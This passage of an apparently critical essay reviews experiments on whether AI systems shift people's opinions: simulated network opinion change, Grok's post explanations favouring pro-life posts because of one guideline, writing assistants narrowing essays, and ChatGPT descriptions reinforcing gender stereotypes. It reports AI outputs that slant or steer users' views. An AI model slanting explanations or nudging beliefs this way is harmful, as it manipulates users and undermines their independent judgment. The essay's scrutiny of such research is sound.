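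The result therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are. The researchers simulated opinion change on the structure of real social networks, but did not measure whether any real person's opinion changed. The title of the Oxford Internet Institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues), goes further than this evidence. The study shows that AI models alter posts, and that this could shift a population's opinions if people respond as the simulations assume.

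A small design decision can slant a chatbot's explanations. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X that has the chatbot Grok explain a post. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported the post's position more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions.

### Opinions are not the same as what people take for granted

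These experiments measured what people supported, what they believed or how many others they thought agreed. None measured whether a concept had come to seem natural. A person can come to favour or oppose basic income and still see it as one policy among several.

The narrower essays in Bhat and colleagues' study come closest to showing one sign of naturalisation, that people cannot name alternatives. But the essays show only what people wrote while the assistant was interrupting them, and the same people might have listed many other topics an hour later.

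Gender stereotypes are a better subject for such research because many people attribute them to the nature of men and women. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose personality traits for men and women with help from short character descriptions written by ChatGPT. Their choices became more stereotyped when the descriptions fitted gender stereotypes, and the bias reversed when the descriptions went against them. But people had the AI's help while choosing, so the result doesn't show that their views of men and women changed.

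With little extra effort, researchers could have added a suitable test to the basic-income experiment by asking people, with no chatbot present, what a government might do if many workers lost their jobs, and counting how many mentioned basic income. Even the chatbots that argued against the policy often began by describing it and its supposed benefits, which may have made it a more familiar option for people whose support for it never changed.
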